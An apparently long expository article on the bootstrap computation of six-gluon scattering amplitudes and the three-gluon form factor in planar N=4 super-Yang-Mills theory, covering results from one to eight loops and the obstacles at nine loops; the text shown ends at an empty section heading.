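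The exponent of the BDS formula contains the one-loop function E⁽¹⁾, which depends on all three of the three-gluon quantities. Dividing the amplitude by the BDS formula therefore multiplies it by powers of E⁽¹⁾ and creates forbidden products, such as the squared sum of dilogarithms in the two-loop remainder function R₆⁽²⁾.

The remedy is to take E⁽¹⁾ out of the divisor:

BDS-like formula = BDS formula × exp[−⅛ Γ(g) E⁽¹⁾]

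The BDS-like formula has the same divergences, but it depends only on two-gluon quantities such as s₁₂. Dividing the amplitude by it leaves the function E(u, v, w), which satisfies the Steinmann relations. These relations determine the divisor up to a constant factor.

### One loop by hand

At weight two, there are three choices for the first letter and nine for the second, which makes 27 words. Nine combinations of these words satisfy integrability. None of them contains a y letter, because integrability and the first-entry condition together exclude the y letters from second place. The constant ζ₂ = π²/6, which has no symbol, is a tenth candidate.

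| Functions | Symbol of the first one | Number | Steinmann relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li₂(1 − 1/u), Li₂(1 − 1/v), Li₂(1 − 1/w) | u ⊗ m_u | 3 | allowed |
| ln²a, ln²b, ln²c | 2 a ⊗ a | 3 | allowed |
| ln a ln b, ln b ln c, ln c ln a | a ⊗ b + b ⊗ a | 3 | forbidden |
| ζ₂ | none | 1 | allowed |

Since bc = 1/u², u ⊗ m_u equals −½ (b ⊗ m_u + c ⊗ m_u). The dilogarithms are allowed because b and c appear next to m_u in these words, but never next to each other. Seven of the ten functions survive. *Bootstrapping a Five-Loop Amplitude Using Steinmann Relations* (Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues, 2016) gives the same count.

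The one-loop amplitude must be a combination of these seven functions, and three conditions determine it.

- Symmetry: the MHV function does not change when any of u, v and w trade places. This leaves three unknowns, one for the sum of the dilogarithms, one for the sum of the squared logarithms and one for ζ₂. At higher loops, E must also stay the same when √Δ changes sign. That turns each y letter into its inverse, so every word must have an even number of them.
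- Final entry: supersymmetry relates certain first derivatives of the amplitude to an amplitude with one more gluon and one loop fewer. For some combinations of derivatives the result is zero. In terms of words, the last letter must be m_u, m_v, m_w or one of the y letters. The squared logarithms end in a, b or c, so they drop out and two unknowns remain.
- Collinear limit: when two neighbouring gluons become parallel, the amplitude must reduce to the known five-gluon amplitude times a known factor. For v → 0 and u + w → 1, the one-loop term must therefore approach −½ ln²v − ½ ln²(u/w) − π²/3. The sum of the dilogarithms has exactly this limit, so its coefficient is 1 and that of ζ₂ is 0.

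The result is the known one-loop function E⁽¹⁾, the sum of the three dilogarithms, obtained without computing any Feynman integrals. The number of unknowns fell from 7 to 3, then 2, then 0, matching the published count. The two-loop function, which once took 17 pages, is just as easy to determine. According to Caron-Huot and colleagues, the symmetries and the collinear limit are enough, because no combination of the allowed weight-four functions vanishes in all three collinear limits.

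### Two more limits

Higher loops leave more unknowns, and physicists use two further limits to determine them.

In the multi-Regge limit, two gluons collide at very high energy and four emerge with widely separated rapidities (rapidity measures speed along the beam). One cross-ratio, u, goes to 1, while the other two, v and w, go to zero at the same rate as 1 − u. The remainder function vanishes in this limit unless u first goes once around zero in the complex plane, as it must to describe a real collision. The L-loop remainder function then becomes a polynomial in ln(1 − u) of degree L − 1. After an integral transform, the amplitude splits into factors, one of which is a power of the energy. Expanding that factor in the coupling shows that lower loops determine every term with ln²(1 − u) or a higher power of the logarithm.

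The flux-tube expansion describes how the amplitude approaches the collinear limit, using the equality between the MHV amplitude and a Wilson loop around a hexagon. A tube of colour flux stretches between two sides of the hexagon, and the remaining sides create excitations that travel along it. Near the collinear limit, T is small and v is approximately T². Terms of order T come from one excitation, and terms of order T² from two excitations or a bound state. In 2013 Benjamin Basso, Amit Sever and Pedro Vieira used integrability to calculate these contributions at any coupling. Their expansion can in principle supply unlimited data for the bootstrap.

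### Three and four loops, 2011 to 2014

Dixon, Drummond and Henn published the three-loop symbol in August 2011, with two numbers still unknown. Flux-tube calculations at the time gave only the terms with the highest power of ln T. These terms fixed 33 of the 59 unknowns that remained after the collinear limit. The team then noticed that the part they had determined used only six different final letters. They required the same of the rest, which reduced the other 26 unknowns to two. This requirement, called the final-entry condition, was still partly a guess, although a supersymmetric version of the Wilson loop suggested the same six letters. Simon Caron-Huot and Song He soon fixed the last two numbers with an equation based on supersymmetry.

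The complete function came two years later, in August 2013. In *Hexagon functions and the three-loop remainder function*, Dixon, Drummond and colleagues (2013) built all the allowed functions up to weight five, including the constants that a symbol omits. These functions were enough to specify the derivatives of the weight-six answer, and the flux-tube terms of order T fixed the rest. Nothing was then left to adjust, so the terms of order T² tested the answer, and they matched exactly. The three-loop function is more complicated than the two-loop one and cannot be written with classical polylogarithms alone, but over large regions it is close to −7 times the two-loop function.

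Four loops followed in February 2014, in a paper by Dixon, Drummond and colleagues (2014), *The four-loop remainder function and multi-Regge behavior at NNLLA*. It includes this count of the unknowns in the symbol of R₆ after each condition:

| Condition | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry and integrability | 75 | 643 | 5,897 |
| Exchanges of u, v and w | 20 | 151 | 1,224 |
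| Sign of √Δ | 18 | 120 | 874 |
| Collinear limit | 4 | 59 | 622 |
| Flux tube, highest power of ln T | 0 | 26 | 482 |
| Final entry | 0 | 2 | 113 |
| Multi-Regge limit | 0 | 2 | 80 |
| Flux tube, order T | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Flux tube, order T² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new input was the flux-tube data of order T², which Basso, Sever and Vieira shared before publishing them. These data fixed four numbers in the symbol that would otherwise have stayed unknown. The finished symbol has 1,544,205 terms. To get from the symbol to the function, the team had to determine the coefficients of 68 terms that the symbol omits. The collinear limit fixed 58 of these coefficients, the terms of order T fixed nine, and the terms of order T² fixed the last one.

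### Five loops, 2016

The list of candidates was growing about ninefold with each loop and had to be shortened to reach five loops. In September 2016 Simon Caron-Huot, Lance Dixon, Andrew McLeod and Matt von Hippel shortened it using the Steinmann relations, which were then more than 50 years old. Earlier bootstraps could not use the relations because they worked with the remainder function, which does not satisfy them. Von Hippel also announced Claude's result in 2026.

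At weight eight, the relations cut the number of functions from 6,916 to 839. At five loops, the MHV ansatz began with 3,105 functions. The final-entry condition and the symmetries reduced the unknowns to 272, the collinear limit to nine, and the multi-Regge limit to zero. The last step needed only the terms with at least two powers of the large logarithm, which follow from lower loops, so the five-loop amplitude required no data from outside the bootstrap. The flux-tube expansion became an independent check, and it agreed at every order the team compared.

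The team also suggested that the relations might make a bootstrap practical in other theories, because they hold in any quantum field theory. Physicists have since applied bootstrap methods to QCD, as in *Bootstrapping two-loop six-gluon amplitudes in QCD*.

### Six and seven loops, 2019

The next improvement came from studying the five-loop answer. In *The Cosmic Galois Group and Extended Steinmann Relations*, Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues (2019) reported which pairs of neighbouring letters occur in the middle of its words. The known rules allowed 43 independent combinations, but the amplitudes through five loops contained only 40, with a ⊗ b, b ⊗ c and c ⊗ a missing. The Steinmann relations forbid these pairs at the start of a word, and the amplitude does not contain them in any position.

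A physical argument supports this stronger rule, the extended Steinmann relations. Moving the momenta around a branch point gives a version of the amplitude that differs from the original by a discontinuity. The Steinmann relations should hold for every such version. The words of a discontinuity have lost their first letter, so a pair of letters from the middle of a word can end up at the front, where the original rule applies. Every amplitude through seven loops satisfies the extended relations, but the argument does not prove that they hold at all loops.

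The effect grows with the weight. These are the numbers of independent symbols that survive each rule:

| Loops | Weight | All words | First entry and integrability | Steinmann | Extended Steinmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 81 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6,561 | 75 | 29 | 26 |
| 3 | 6 | 531,441 | 643 | 134 | 98 |
| 4 | 8 | 43 million | 5,897 | 562 | 340 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.5 billion | not computed | 2,192 | 1,085 |
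| 6 | 12 | 282 billion | not computed | 8,240 | 3,224 |

The symbols can be built one weight at a time, without writing out the 282 billion words. Each step attaches the nine letters in turn to the end of every known symbol and imposes the rules on the last two letters. Weight 11 has 1,887 symbols, so weight 12 starts with 1,887 × 9 = 16,983 unknowns. Solving the equations leaves 3,224 independent symbols.

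The team also had to reduce the number of constants. There are 47 constants through weight 12, including ζ₂ and ζ₃, that could appear on their own or multiply functions of lower weight. It found that only five of them, ζ₄, ζ₆, ζ₈, ζ₁₀ and ζ₁₂, have to be independent members of the list. The others occur only in fixed combinations with functions. This is part of a pattern called the coaction principle, which limits the constants at high loop order to those compatible with lower-weight functions. At three loops, for example, the list has 98 functions with a symbol, six products of ζ₄ with a weight-two function, and ζ₆, for a total of 105.

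The amplitude fits into this smaller list only after division by one more constant, ρ = 1 + 8ζ₃² g⁶ − 160 ζ₃ζ₅ g⁸ + … . Without this division, the three-loop MHV and NMHV functions at u = v = w = 1 both contain 8ζ₃², a term the coaction principle forbids. The constant has no symbol, so it does not affect the Steinmann relations.

In March 2019 the team published the amplitude at six and seven loops in *Six-Gluon Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory*. They counted the remaining unknowns through six loops. The last column is for the NMHV amplitude, and the others are for MHV.

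| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6, NMHV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All allowed functions | 6 | 27 | 105 | 372 | 1,214 | 3,692 | 3,692 |
| Symmetry | 2 | 7 | 22 | 66 | 197 | 567 | 1,795 |
| Final entry | 1 | 4 | 11 | 30 | 85 | 236 | 102 |
| Collinear limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 17 |
| Multi-Regge, highest power of the logarithm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Multi-Regge, all powers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
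| Flux tube, order T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flux tube, order T² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts treat ρ as known, but it added as many as three unknowns in some of the middle rows. The numbers 3,692 and 1,795 may be off by about one.

In the six-loop MHV column, one unknown unexpectedly survives the entire multi-Regge limit and the flux-tube terms of order T. It multiplies a function whose words all end in y letters and which vanishes in both limits. No such function exists below weight 12, so the problem had not appeared at five loops. A single flux-tube term of order T², from a bound state of two gluons, fixed the coefficient. The other terms that the team compared at that order agreed with the result.

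The same thing happened at seven loops, where the near-collinear limit was much harder to compute. The team instead looked at the point where u, v and w all go to zero. Through six loops, the remainder function grows there only as the square of logarithms, but the leftover function contains terms such as ln⁶u ln⁴v ln⁴w. The team assumed that this slow growth continues at seven loops and chose the coefficient that removes these terms. They then checked the answer against flux-tube predictions of order T and T², and it agreed.

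A conjectured formula expressed the NMHV amplitude in terms of derivatives of the MHV amplitude one loop higher. It worked up to the five-loop MHV amplitude but fails at six and seven loops. At six loops, its only error is a wrong coefficient for the unexpected new function. Using the formula in place of the flux-tube data would have given a wrong six-loop amplitude that still had the right multi-Regge limit.

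### Where the method stood in 2019

The NMHV amplitude was computed through six loops. It requires two functions instead of one, and they have less symmetry than the MHV function. Dixon and von Hippel extended it to three loops in *Bootstrapping an NMHV amplitude through three loops* (2014), and *The four-loop six-gluon NMHV ratio function* (2015) added the fourth. The five- and six-loop results appeared with their MHV counterparts.

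The rules also apply to seven gluons, where the alphabet is larger. *Heptagons from the Steinmann Cluster Bootstrap* (2016) gives the MHV symbol at four loops, and *The Steinmann Cluster Bootstrap for N=4 Super Yang-Mills Amplitudes* (2020) reports the NMHV symbol, also at four loops.

For six gluons, the physical conditions were more than enough to determine the amplitude, and the bottleneck was building the list of functions. The functions had become too long to write as polylogarithms, so the team stored each one as a table of its derivatives, together with its value at u = v = w = 1. For example, the value of E⁽²⁾ at that point is −π⁴/9.

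Standard algebra programs could build these tables up to weight 11. Weights 12 and 13 required specialised software for large systems of equations. For weight 14, which seven loops require, the team wrote their own C++ code and built only the functions with permitted final letters. The code did arithmetic on remainders after division by a prime number, which kept the numerators and denominators of fractions from growing too large. Eight loops require weight 16, which Dixon and Liu reached in 2023 by starting from a simpler quantity.

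## Eight loops through a simpler quantity, 2020 to 2023

Dixon and Liu computed the six-gluon MHV amplitude at eight loops in 2023, four years after the seven-loop result. They started from the three-gluon form factor, a simpler function already known at eight loops, rather than extending the seven-loop calculation. They used an unexplained relation called antipodal duality to convert the form factor into the amplitude's symbol on a two-dimensional surface, then used the bootstrap to determine the rest.

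### Why the direct method stopped at seven loops

By seven loops, the list of functions had become the bottleneck. According to *Transforming the Bootstrap* (2024), the unknowns and the equations both grow about fourfold with each loop. The number of symbols that satisfy the extended Steinmann relations tripled from five loops to six. If it kept tripling, there would be nearly 30,000 at weight 16, which eight loops require.

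The three-gluon form factor is easier to bootstrap than the six-gluon amplitude because it has two variables instead of three and six letters instead of nine.

### The three-gluon form factor

A form factor is the amplitude for an operator, acting at one point in empty space, to produce a given set of particles. Here the operator is tr φ², where φ is one of the theory's scalar fields and the trace makes the operator colour-neutral. The operator supplies a total momentum q, which three gluons carry away.

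The closest real process is a Higgs boson turning into three gluons. The Higgs boson couples to gluons only indirectly, through a loop of top quarks, and the same interaction in reverse produces most of the Higgs bosons at the Large Hadron Collider. Dixon explains in *Another 8 Loop Form Factor in Planar N=4 SYM* (2025) that twice the top quark's mass is about 350 GeV, well above the Higgs boson's 125 GeV, so the loop acts almost like a single point. Physicists can then replace the loop with an operator made from two gluon fields. In the N=4 theory, supersymmetry puts part of that operator in the same family as tr φ².

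With two gluons, the form factor is only a number at each loop order. With three, it depends on the ratios

U = s₁₂/q², V = s₂₃/q², W = s₃₁/q²

Capital letters distinguish the ratios U, V and W from the amplitude's cross-ratios u, v and w. The gluons are massless, so s₁₂ + s₂₃ + s₃₁ = q² and U + V + W = 1, which means only two of the ratios are independent. If a Higgs boson at rest decays into three gluons of equal energy, U = V = W = 1/3.

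The six letters have the same form as six of the amplitude's nine:

A = U/(VW), B = V/(UW), C = W/(UV)

M_U = (1 − U)/U, M_V = (1 − V)/V, M_W = (1 − W)/W

There are no square roots and therefore no counterparts of the y letters. After division by a BDS-like formula that contains the divergences, the form factor becomes a finite function,

F(U, V, W) = 1 + g² F⁽¹⁾ + g⁴ F⁽²⁾ + …

with the one-loop term

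F⁽¹⁾ = 2 Li₂(1 − 1/U) + 2 Li₂(1 − 1/V) + 2 Li₂(1 − 1/W)

### From two loops to eight

Andreas Brandhuber, Gabriele Travaglini and Gang Yang calculated the two-loop form factor in 2012. In *A Three-Point Form Factor Through Five Loops* (2020), Dixon, McLeod and Wilhelm assumed that the six letters in that result would be enough at higher loops, and bootstrapped the form factor at three, four and five loops.

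As with the amplitude, the first letter must be A, B or C. The team also noticed that M_U, M_V and M_W are never adjacent to one another. With these rules and integrability, the number of independent symbols at weight n is exactly 3ⁿ. This grows faster than the amplitude's list, which increases by a factor of about 1.8 per weight, so determining the form factor required other strong conditions.

One source was a flux-tube expansion that Amit Sever, Alexander Tumanov and Matthias Wilhelm had just developed for form factors. The three gluon momenta add up to q instead of zero, so they do not form a closed polygon. The corresponding Wilson loop is an endless zigzag that repeats every three sides. Its flux tube absorbs excitations only in pairs, so the corrections to the collinear limit start at order T² instead of T.

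The other source was the end of the symbol. The last letter is always M_U, M_V or M_W, and further rules restrict the last two letters, the last three and so on. The team found these rules by inspecting finished results. An L-loop result gives all the rules for the last L letters, which the team could then use at the next loop order.

Dixon, Gürdoğan and colleagues (2022) added six, seven and eight loops in *Bootstrapping a Stress-Tensor Form Factor through Eight Loops*. They found that A never appears next to M_U, B never appears next to M_V, and C never appears next to M_W, and that certain three-letter combinations never occur. At weight 8, the new rules reduced the number of symbols from 6,561 to 1,470, and a comparison with the functions in the lower-loop answers reduced it further to 1,290.

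They also built the 16-letter words from both ends, joining a front half to a back half. The rules allow 1,290 independent fronts and, before the eight-loop answer was known, 289 independent backs, which make about 373,000 combinations. The rules for neighbouring letters must also hold across the join, and solving the resulting equations was the most demanding part of the work.

Each row shows, from left to right, how many unknowns are left in the symbol after each condition. A dash means the team did not count them.

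| Loops | All allowed symbols | Exchanges of U, V and W | Last L − 1 letters | No L-fold discontinuity in W | Collinear limit | Flux tube, T² lnᴸ⁻¹T | Flux tube, T² lnᴸ⁻²T | Flux tube, T² lnᴸ⁻³T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 249 | 51 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,290 | 247 | 20 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6,654 | 1,219 | 44 | 38 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
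| 6 | 34,219 | – | 86 | 75 | 19 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | – | – | 191 | 171 | 70 | 56 | 36 | 0 |
| 8 | – | – | 191 | 164 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The discontinuity condition applies to the form factor's remainder function. Eight loops needed less flux-tube data than seven, probably because the seven-loop answer had revealed an unusually large number of new rules for the last letters. The eight-loop answer revealed about as many more new rules, so the team expected nine loops to need as little data as eight.

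The flux-tube terms that were not needed served as checks. At eight loops, the team compared every power of ln T at order T², as a series in the expansion's second variable, S, up to at least S²⁰, and all of them agreed.

### The symbols, from 6 words to 1.67 billion

The one-loop symbol has six words:

−A⊗M_V − A⊗M_W − B⊗M_U − B⊗M_W − C⊗M_U − C⊗M_V

The two-loop symbol has 12, in two groups of six:

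4 (A⊗M_V⊗M_V⊗M_V + A⊗M_W⊗M_W⊗M_W + B⊗M_U⊗M_U⊗M_U + B⊗M_W⊗M_W⊗M_W + C⊗M_U⊗M_U⊗M_U + C⊗M_V⊗M_V⊗M_V)

\+ 2 (A⊗A⊗A⊗M_V + A⊗A⊗A⊗M_W + B⊗B⊗B⊗M_U + B⊗B⊗B⊗M_W + C⊗C⊗C⊗M_U + C⊗C⊗C⊗M_V)

Exchanging U, V and W turns any word in a group into the other five, so the two-loop symbol has only two different words, up to these exchanges. Some papers define A, B and C with a square root, which changes the coefficients but not the number of words.

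This simplicity ends at three loops. Dixon, Gürdoğan and colleagues (2021), in *Folding Amplitudes into Form Factors*, published the number of words at each order:

| Loops | Letters per word | Words in the symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 636 |
| 4 | 8 | 11,208 |
| 5 | 10 | 263,880 |
| 6 | 12 | 4,916,466 |
| 7 | 14 | 92,954,568 |
| 8 | 16 | 1,671,656,292 |

Six letters can form 6¹⁶ words of length 16, or about 2.8 trillion, and only 0.06% of them appear at eight loops. The full list is still too long to store conveniently, so the published file groups the words by their last eight letters. There are 279 independent endings, which cyclic symmetry reduces to 93. In this form the eight-loop symbol takes up 154 megabytes.

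### Antipodal duality

The 2021 paper reported that reversing every word in the form factor's symbol and translating the letters gives the symbol of the six-gluon MHV amplitude on a particular surface. The relation holds separately at each loop order. Its name comes from the antipode, an operation on polylogarithms that reverses the words of a symbol. The antipode also multiplies a word of m letters by (−1)ᵐ, but at L loops every word has 2L letters, so this factor is always 1.

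The form factor has two variables and the amplitude has three, so the relation can cover only part of the amplitude. This part is the parity-preserving surface, where

Δ = (1 − u − v − w)² − 4uvw = 0

On this surface, the six gluon momenta lie in a three-dimensional subspace of four-dimensional spacetime. A reflection through that subspace leaves them unchanged, so the configuration is its own mirror image. The letters y_u, y_v and y_w equal 1 there and drop out of the symbol, leaving six letters, the same number as in the form factor.

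Each pair of values for U and V gives a point on the surface:

u = VW / [(1 − V)(1 − W)]

v = UW / [(1 − U)(1 − W)]

w = UV / [(1 − U)(1 − V)]

For example, U = V = W = 1/3 gives u = v = w = 1/4. Inserting these formulas into the amplitude's letters, and using U + V + W = 1, gives the translation:

| Form factor | Amplitude |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | m_u, m_v, m_w |
| M_U, M_V, M_W | √a, √b, √c |

The first row follows from 1 − u = U / [(1 − V)(1 − W)], so m_u = (1 − u)/u = U/(VW) = A. In a symbol, each square root becomes a factor of ½.

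At one loop, the conversion of the word −B⊗M_U takes three steps:

1. Reverse the word, which gives −M_U⊗B.
2. Translate the letters, which gives −√a⊗m_v.
3. Take out the factor from the square root, which gives −½ a⊗m_v.

The other five words work in the same way, and the sum is

−½ (a⊗m_v + a⊗m_w + b⊗m_u + b⊗m_w + c⊗m_u + c⊗m_v)

This is the symbol of E⁽¹⁾, the amplitude's one-loop function, whose three dilogarithms contribute two words each. The one-loop amplitude has no y letters, so here the surface gives the complete symbol.

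The two functions have different values at corresponding points. F⁽¹⁾ is −8.62 at U = V = W = 1/3, while E⁽¹⁾ is −5.82 at u = v = w = 1/4. Reversing the words in the symbol of F⁽¹⁾ gives the symbol of a different function, −2 Li₂(U) − ln²U plus the same terms for V and W. That function equals −5.82 at U = V = W = 1/3, in agreement with the amplitude.

At two loops, the word 2 A⊗A⊗A⊗M_V becomes b⊗m_u⊗m_u⊗m_u, and 4 A⊗M_V⊗M_V⊗M_V becomes ½ b⊗b⊗b⊗m_u. The two-loop amplitude on the surface consists of these two kinds of word, with the same coefficients.

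### Evidence without a derivation

The team completed the eight-loop form factor before it discovered the duality, so the form factor and the amplitude came from separate calculations. Their symbols agree at every order from one loop to seven, where almost 93 million coefficients match.

The team also compared constants that the symbol omits. At u = v = w = 1, where U and V go to infinity, both functions are combinations of zeta values and related numbers. These numbers can also be written as words, using a notation called the f-alphabet, in which the letters are odd numbers. At four loops the amplitude contains 120 f₃,₅ and the form factor contains 120 f₅,₃, so these words are also reversed. The same is true at five loops, where one function contains −2688 f₃,₇ − 1560 f₅,₅ and the other contains −2688 f₇,₃ − 1560 f₅,₅. Through three loops, the team confirmed the relation for the complete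 functions on the surface.

All these comparisons leave out terms with a factor of π, because the antipode is not defined for iπ. The duality therefore cannot predict terms such as π² times a function of lower weight.

The duality also explained some of the form factor's rules. The extended Steinmann relations forbid a next to b in the amplitude, and the duality translates this into a rule that M_U never appears next to M_V in the form factor. That rule had no known physical origin in the form factor. The Steinmann relations concern crossing cuts in three-gluon quantities, whereas the form factor depends only on two-gluon quantities and q². Dixon recalls that the resemblance had mystified the team for a while.

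Nobody had derived the duality, and it is hard to interpret physically because it reverses the words. The first letter of a word describes a function's branch cuts and the last describes its derivatives, so the branch cuts of one function determine the derivatives of the other. Dixon and Li still described it as "not well understood" in 2026.

A more general relation appeared in 2022, for the form factor with four gluons. When two of the four become parallel, it reduces to the three-gluon form factor, and when three become parallel, it reduces to the six-gluon amplitude. The four-gluon form factor turned out to be antipodally dual to itself. This self-duality exchanges the two limits, so it includes the earlier duality as a special case. It has no derivation either, and the evidence for it covers fewer loops. It was found at two loops, and Dixon reported in 2025 that it also holds at four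 loops when the momenta lie in three dimensions.

### Reversing the eight-loop symbol

Dixon and Liu obtained the amplitude's symbol on the surface from the eight-loop form factor. The translation involves a simple substitution, but it also reverses the words, which was harder because the compressed file grouped all 1.67 billion of them by their endings. They unpacked the file only until the words were grouped by their last three letters, which left four independent groups of 36 million to 95 million words each. They then used the rules for first and last letters to regroup the words from the other end.

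To check the result, they counted the words again. In the form factor, 557,218,764 words end in each of the three possible last letters. After the reversal, the same number end in each of the amplitude's three possible last letters on the surface.

### Extending the answer to all momenta

Words with y letters vanish on the surface, so they had to be found another way. If two amplitudes agree everywhere on the surface, their difference vanishes there, so Dixon and Liu needed to know how many allowed functions vanish there. Through weight 10 there are none, and the form factor completely determines the amplitude's symbol. There is one at weight 12, three at weight 14 and nine at weight 16. The weight-12 function is the one that had left an unexpected unknown in the six-loop bootstrap. The words of all these functions end in a y letter. Only three combinations of the nine at weight 16 have the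 amplitude's symmetry under exchanges of u, v and w, so at most three unknowns could remain.

Dixon and Liu avoided building functions of weight 16 by working with the functions left after five derivatives. These have weight 11, and the full list of functions at that weight already existed. Each one corresponds to a five-letter ending, and the rules allow 424 independent endings. The surface completely determined the weight-11 function for the 108 endings without y letters.

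They found the other 316 from the rules for neighbouring letters. For example, the function that multiplies u ⊗ y_u in a symbol must equal the function that multiplies y_u ⊗ u. If one is known, so is the other. Solving for all 316 together would have involved 236,175 unknowns, so they proceeded in stages, according to where the last y letter stands:

| Position of the last y letter | Functions found | Most unknowns at once |
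|---|---|---|
| fifth from the end | 99 | 1,503 |
| fourth from the end | 69 | not stated |
| third from the end | 54 | 9,832 |
| second from the end | 24 | 15,819 |
| last | 70 | 58,128 |

For the final stage they did the arithmetic modulo several prime numbers and reconstructed the fractions afterwards. Three unknowns were left, as expected.

The amplitude's behavior near the point u = v = w = 0, called the origin, fixed two of the three unknowns. The origin provides new information because Δ = 1 there, so it is not on the surface. In 2020 Benjamin Basso, Dixon and Georgios Papathanasiou had proposed a formula for the amplitude near the origin at every loop order, in which the remainder function grows only as the square of logarithms. The third unknown multiplies a function whose symbol vanishes at the origin, but the function itself does not vanish there once the constants that the symbol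 omits are included. Dixon and Liu fixed this unknown while finding those constants.

### From the symbol to the function

The constants at weight 11 brought in another 53,033 unknowns, which nearly all disappeared at the first step:

| Condition | Unknowns left |
|---|---|
| None | 53,033 |
| Neighbouring letters and symmetry | 65 |
| Collinear limit | 17 |
| Behaviour at the origin | 2 |
| No new independent functions | 1 |
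| One term of the flux-tube expansion | 0 |

The fifth row relies on a pattern in the symbol, where only 384 of the 424 functions were independent. Dixon and Liu required the same number to be independent after they added the constants. This assumption is plausible, but it is not a known physical law.

They then had to integrate five times to return from weight 11 to weight 16. Each integration can introduce new constants. Symmetry and the branch-cut rules reduced these to 16 numbers at u = v = w = 1. The collinear limit fixed five of the numbers, and the flux-tube expansion fixed three. They found the other eight by calculating the function along two different lines and requiring the results to agree where the lines meet.

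The finished function can be evaluated at any point. At u = v = w = 1, the eight-loop coefficient of the remainder function, which multiplies g¹⁶, is about −73.7 million, compared with −10.8 at two loops. When g = 0.1, the eight-loop term is about −7 × 10⁻⁹.

### The checks

Most of what physicists knew about the amplitude had not gone into the calculation, so it was available for tests:

- **Origin.** The full eight-loop value agreed with the 2020 formula. The construction had used only part of this information.
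- **Near-collinear limit.** Terms of order T agreed with the flux-tube expansion up to S¹¹ for all powers of ln T, and up to S⁴¹ for the fourth and higher powers.
- **Multi-Regge limit.** The result had the expected high-energy behaviour.
- **Self-crossing limit.** When two opposite sides of the hexagonal Wilson loop almost touch, the amplitude develops large logarithms of their separation. A formula valid at every loop order predicts these terms, and they all agreed.
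- **Factorisation.** In a limit where two cross-ratios become large, a derivative of the MHV amplitude must match the NMHV amplitude one loop lower. The eight-loop function agreed with a seven-loop NMHV result by Dixon and Falko Dulat, which was still unpublished.

These tests also support antipodal duality at eight loops, where nobody had another amplitude to compare with the form factor. If the duality had failed, the reversed symbol would probably not have extended to a function that satisfied all the other conditions.

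Dixon and Liu had used the duality only for the symbol, so the constants provided a further test. In the f-alphabet, the eight-loop amplitude at u = v = w = 1 has nine terms without a factor of π. Reversing their words gives the corresponding terms in the form factor, with the same coefficients. The prediction also held along the line where u = 1 and v = w.

Dixon and Liu suggested that the strategy could work without the duality. Other amplitudes also have parity-preserving surfaces with fewer letters, so physicists could bootstrap an amplitude on such a surface first and then extend the result to all momenta.

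## Three years at eight loops, 2023 to August 2026

After Dixon and Liu reached eight loops in August 2023, nobody published a nine-loop six-gluon amplitude for three years. Physicists knew what the next calculation would involve, but it was too large for their programs. Some developed better ways to organise and solve the equations, and others trained small neural networks to predict the answer. In August 2026 von Hippel challenged AI companies to compute the nine-loop amplitude.

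### What nine loops required

At the growth rate that had made the direct bootstrap impractical for eight loops, its list for nine would contain almost 90,000 symbols of weight 18. The three-gluon form factor had offered a way around that list at eight loops, but nobody knew the form factor at nine. Its words have 18 letters, and there are a great many of them:

| Loops | Possible words | Left after the simple rules | Nonzero coefficients |
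|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 78 billion | 190 million | 93 million |
| 8 | 2.8 trillion | 3.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 9 | 102 trillion | 61 billion | about 30 billion (estimate) |

Under the simple rules, certain letters cannot come first, last or next to each other. The figures for nine loops come from *AI for amplitudes* (Pagès, 2026), a talk on machine learning for this problem.

Linear relations connect the coefficients, so physicists don't need a separate unknown for every word. But there can be several times more equations than unknowns, and nobody can tell in advance which equations are redundant. Because the numbers of equations and unknowns each grow about fourfold with each loop, *Transforming the Bootstrap* estimates that the computing required grows by a factor of 16 or more per loop and concludes that the method becomes infeasible beyond about nine loops.

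Memory was a more immediate limit. According to 新智元, the established method gives about 1.85 million unknowns at nine loops, and the equations do not fit in memory. A full square table for that many unknowns has 3.4 trillion entries and takes up 27 terabytes at eight bytes each. Almost all the entries are zero at first, and programs save space by storing only the nonzero ones. But solving the equations means adding multiples of one equation to another, which gradually replaces zeros with numbers that must be stored.

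The calculation is also fragile. Programs build each function from functions of lower weight, so one wrong sign early on affects everything after it. Dixon, who had been working on nine loops with his group since 2023, compared the process to building a house of cards or baking a soufflé, because a single coding error makes it all collapse. 韩 reports that physicists therefore have to check their intermediate results repeatedly.

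Even a finished nine-loop form factor would give the amplitude only on the parity-preserving surface. Extending it to all momenta would be harder than at eight loops, because a weight-18 function needs seven derivatives to reach weight 11, while Dixon and Liu had needed five. The number of possible endings grows with each derivative.

### The sewing matrix

Building the words from both ends, as in the eight-loop form factor calculation, makes the problem much smaller. The unknowns are then the numbers that combine each front part of a word with each back part, arranged in a table that physicists call the sewing matrix.

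Pagès gives the one-loop form factor as an example. The fronts are A, B and C, the backs are M_U, M_V and M_W, and the sewing matrix is:

| | M_U | M_V | M_W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The −1 in the first row stands for the words −A⊗M_V and −A⊗M_W. The matrix starts with nine unknowns. A never appears next to M_U, B never next to M_V, and C never next to M_W, so the diagonal is zero. The other six entries are equal because exchanging U, V and W turns any one of them into the others, which leaves one unknown.

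At higher loops, a front or back can be a combination of words, such as B⊗C + C⊗B, because integrability rules out either word alone. For nine loops, Pagès counts 1,251 fronts with eight letters and 809 backs with ten. Pairing them gives about a million unknowns instead of 30 billion. The total depends on where the words are cut and which rules are applied beforehand, which can explain other counts, such as 1.85 million.

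### A second form factor at eight loops

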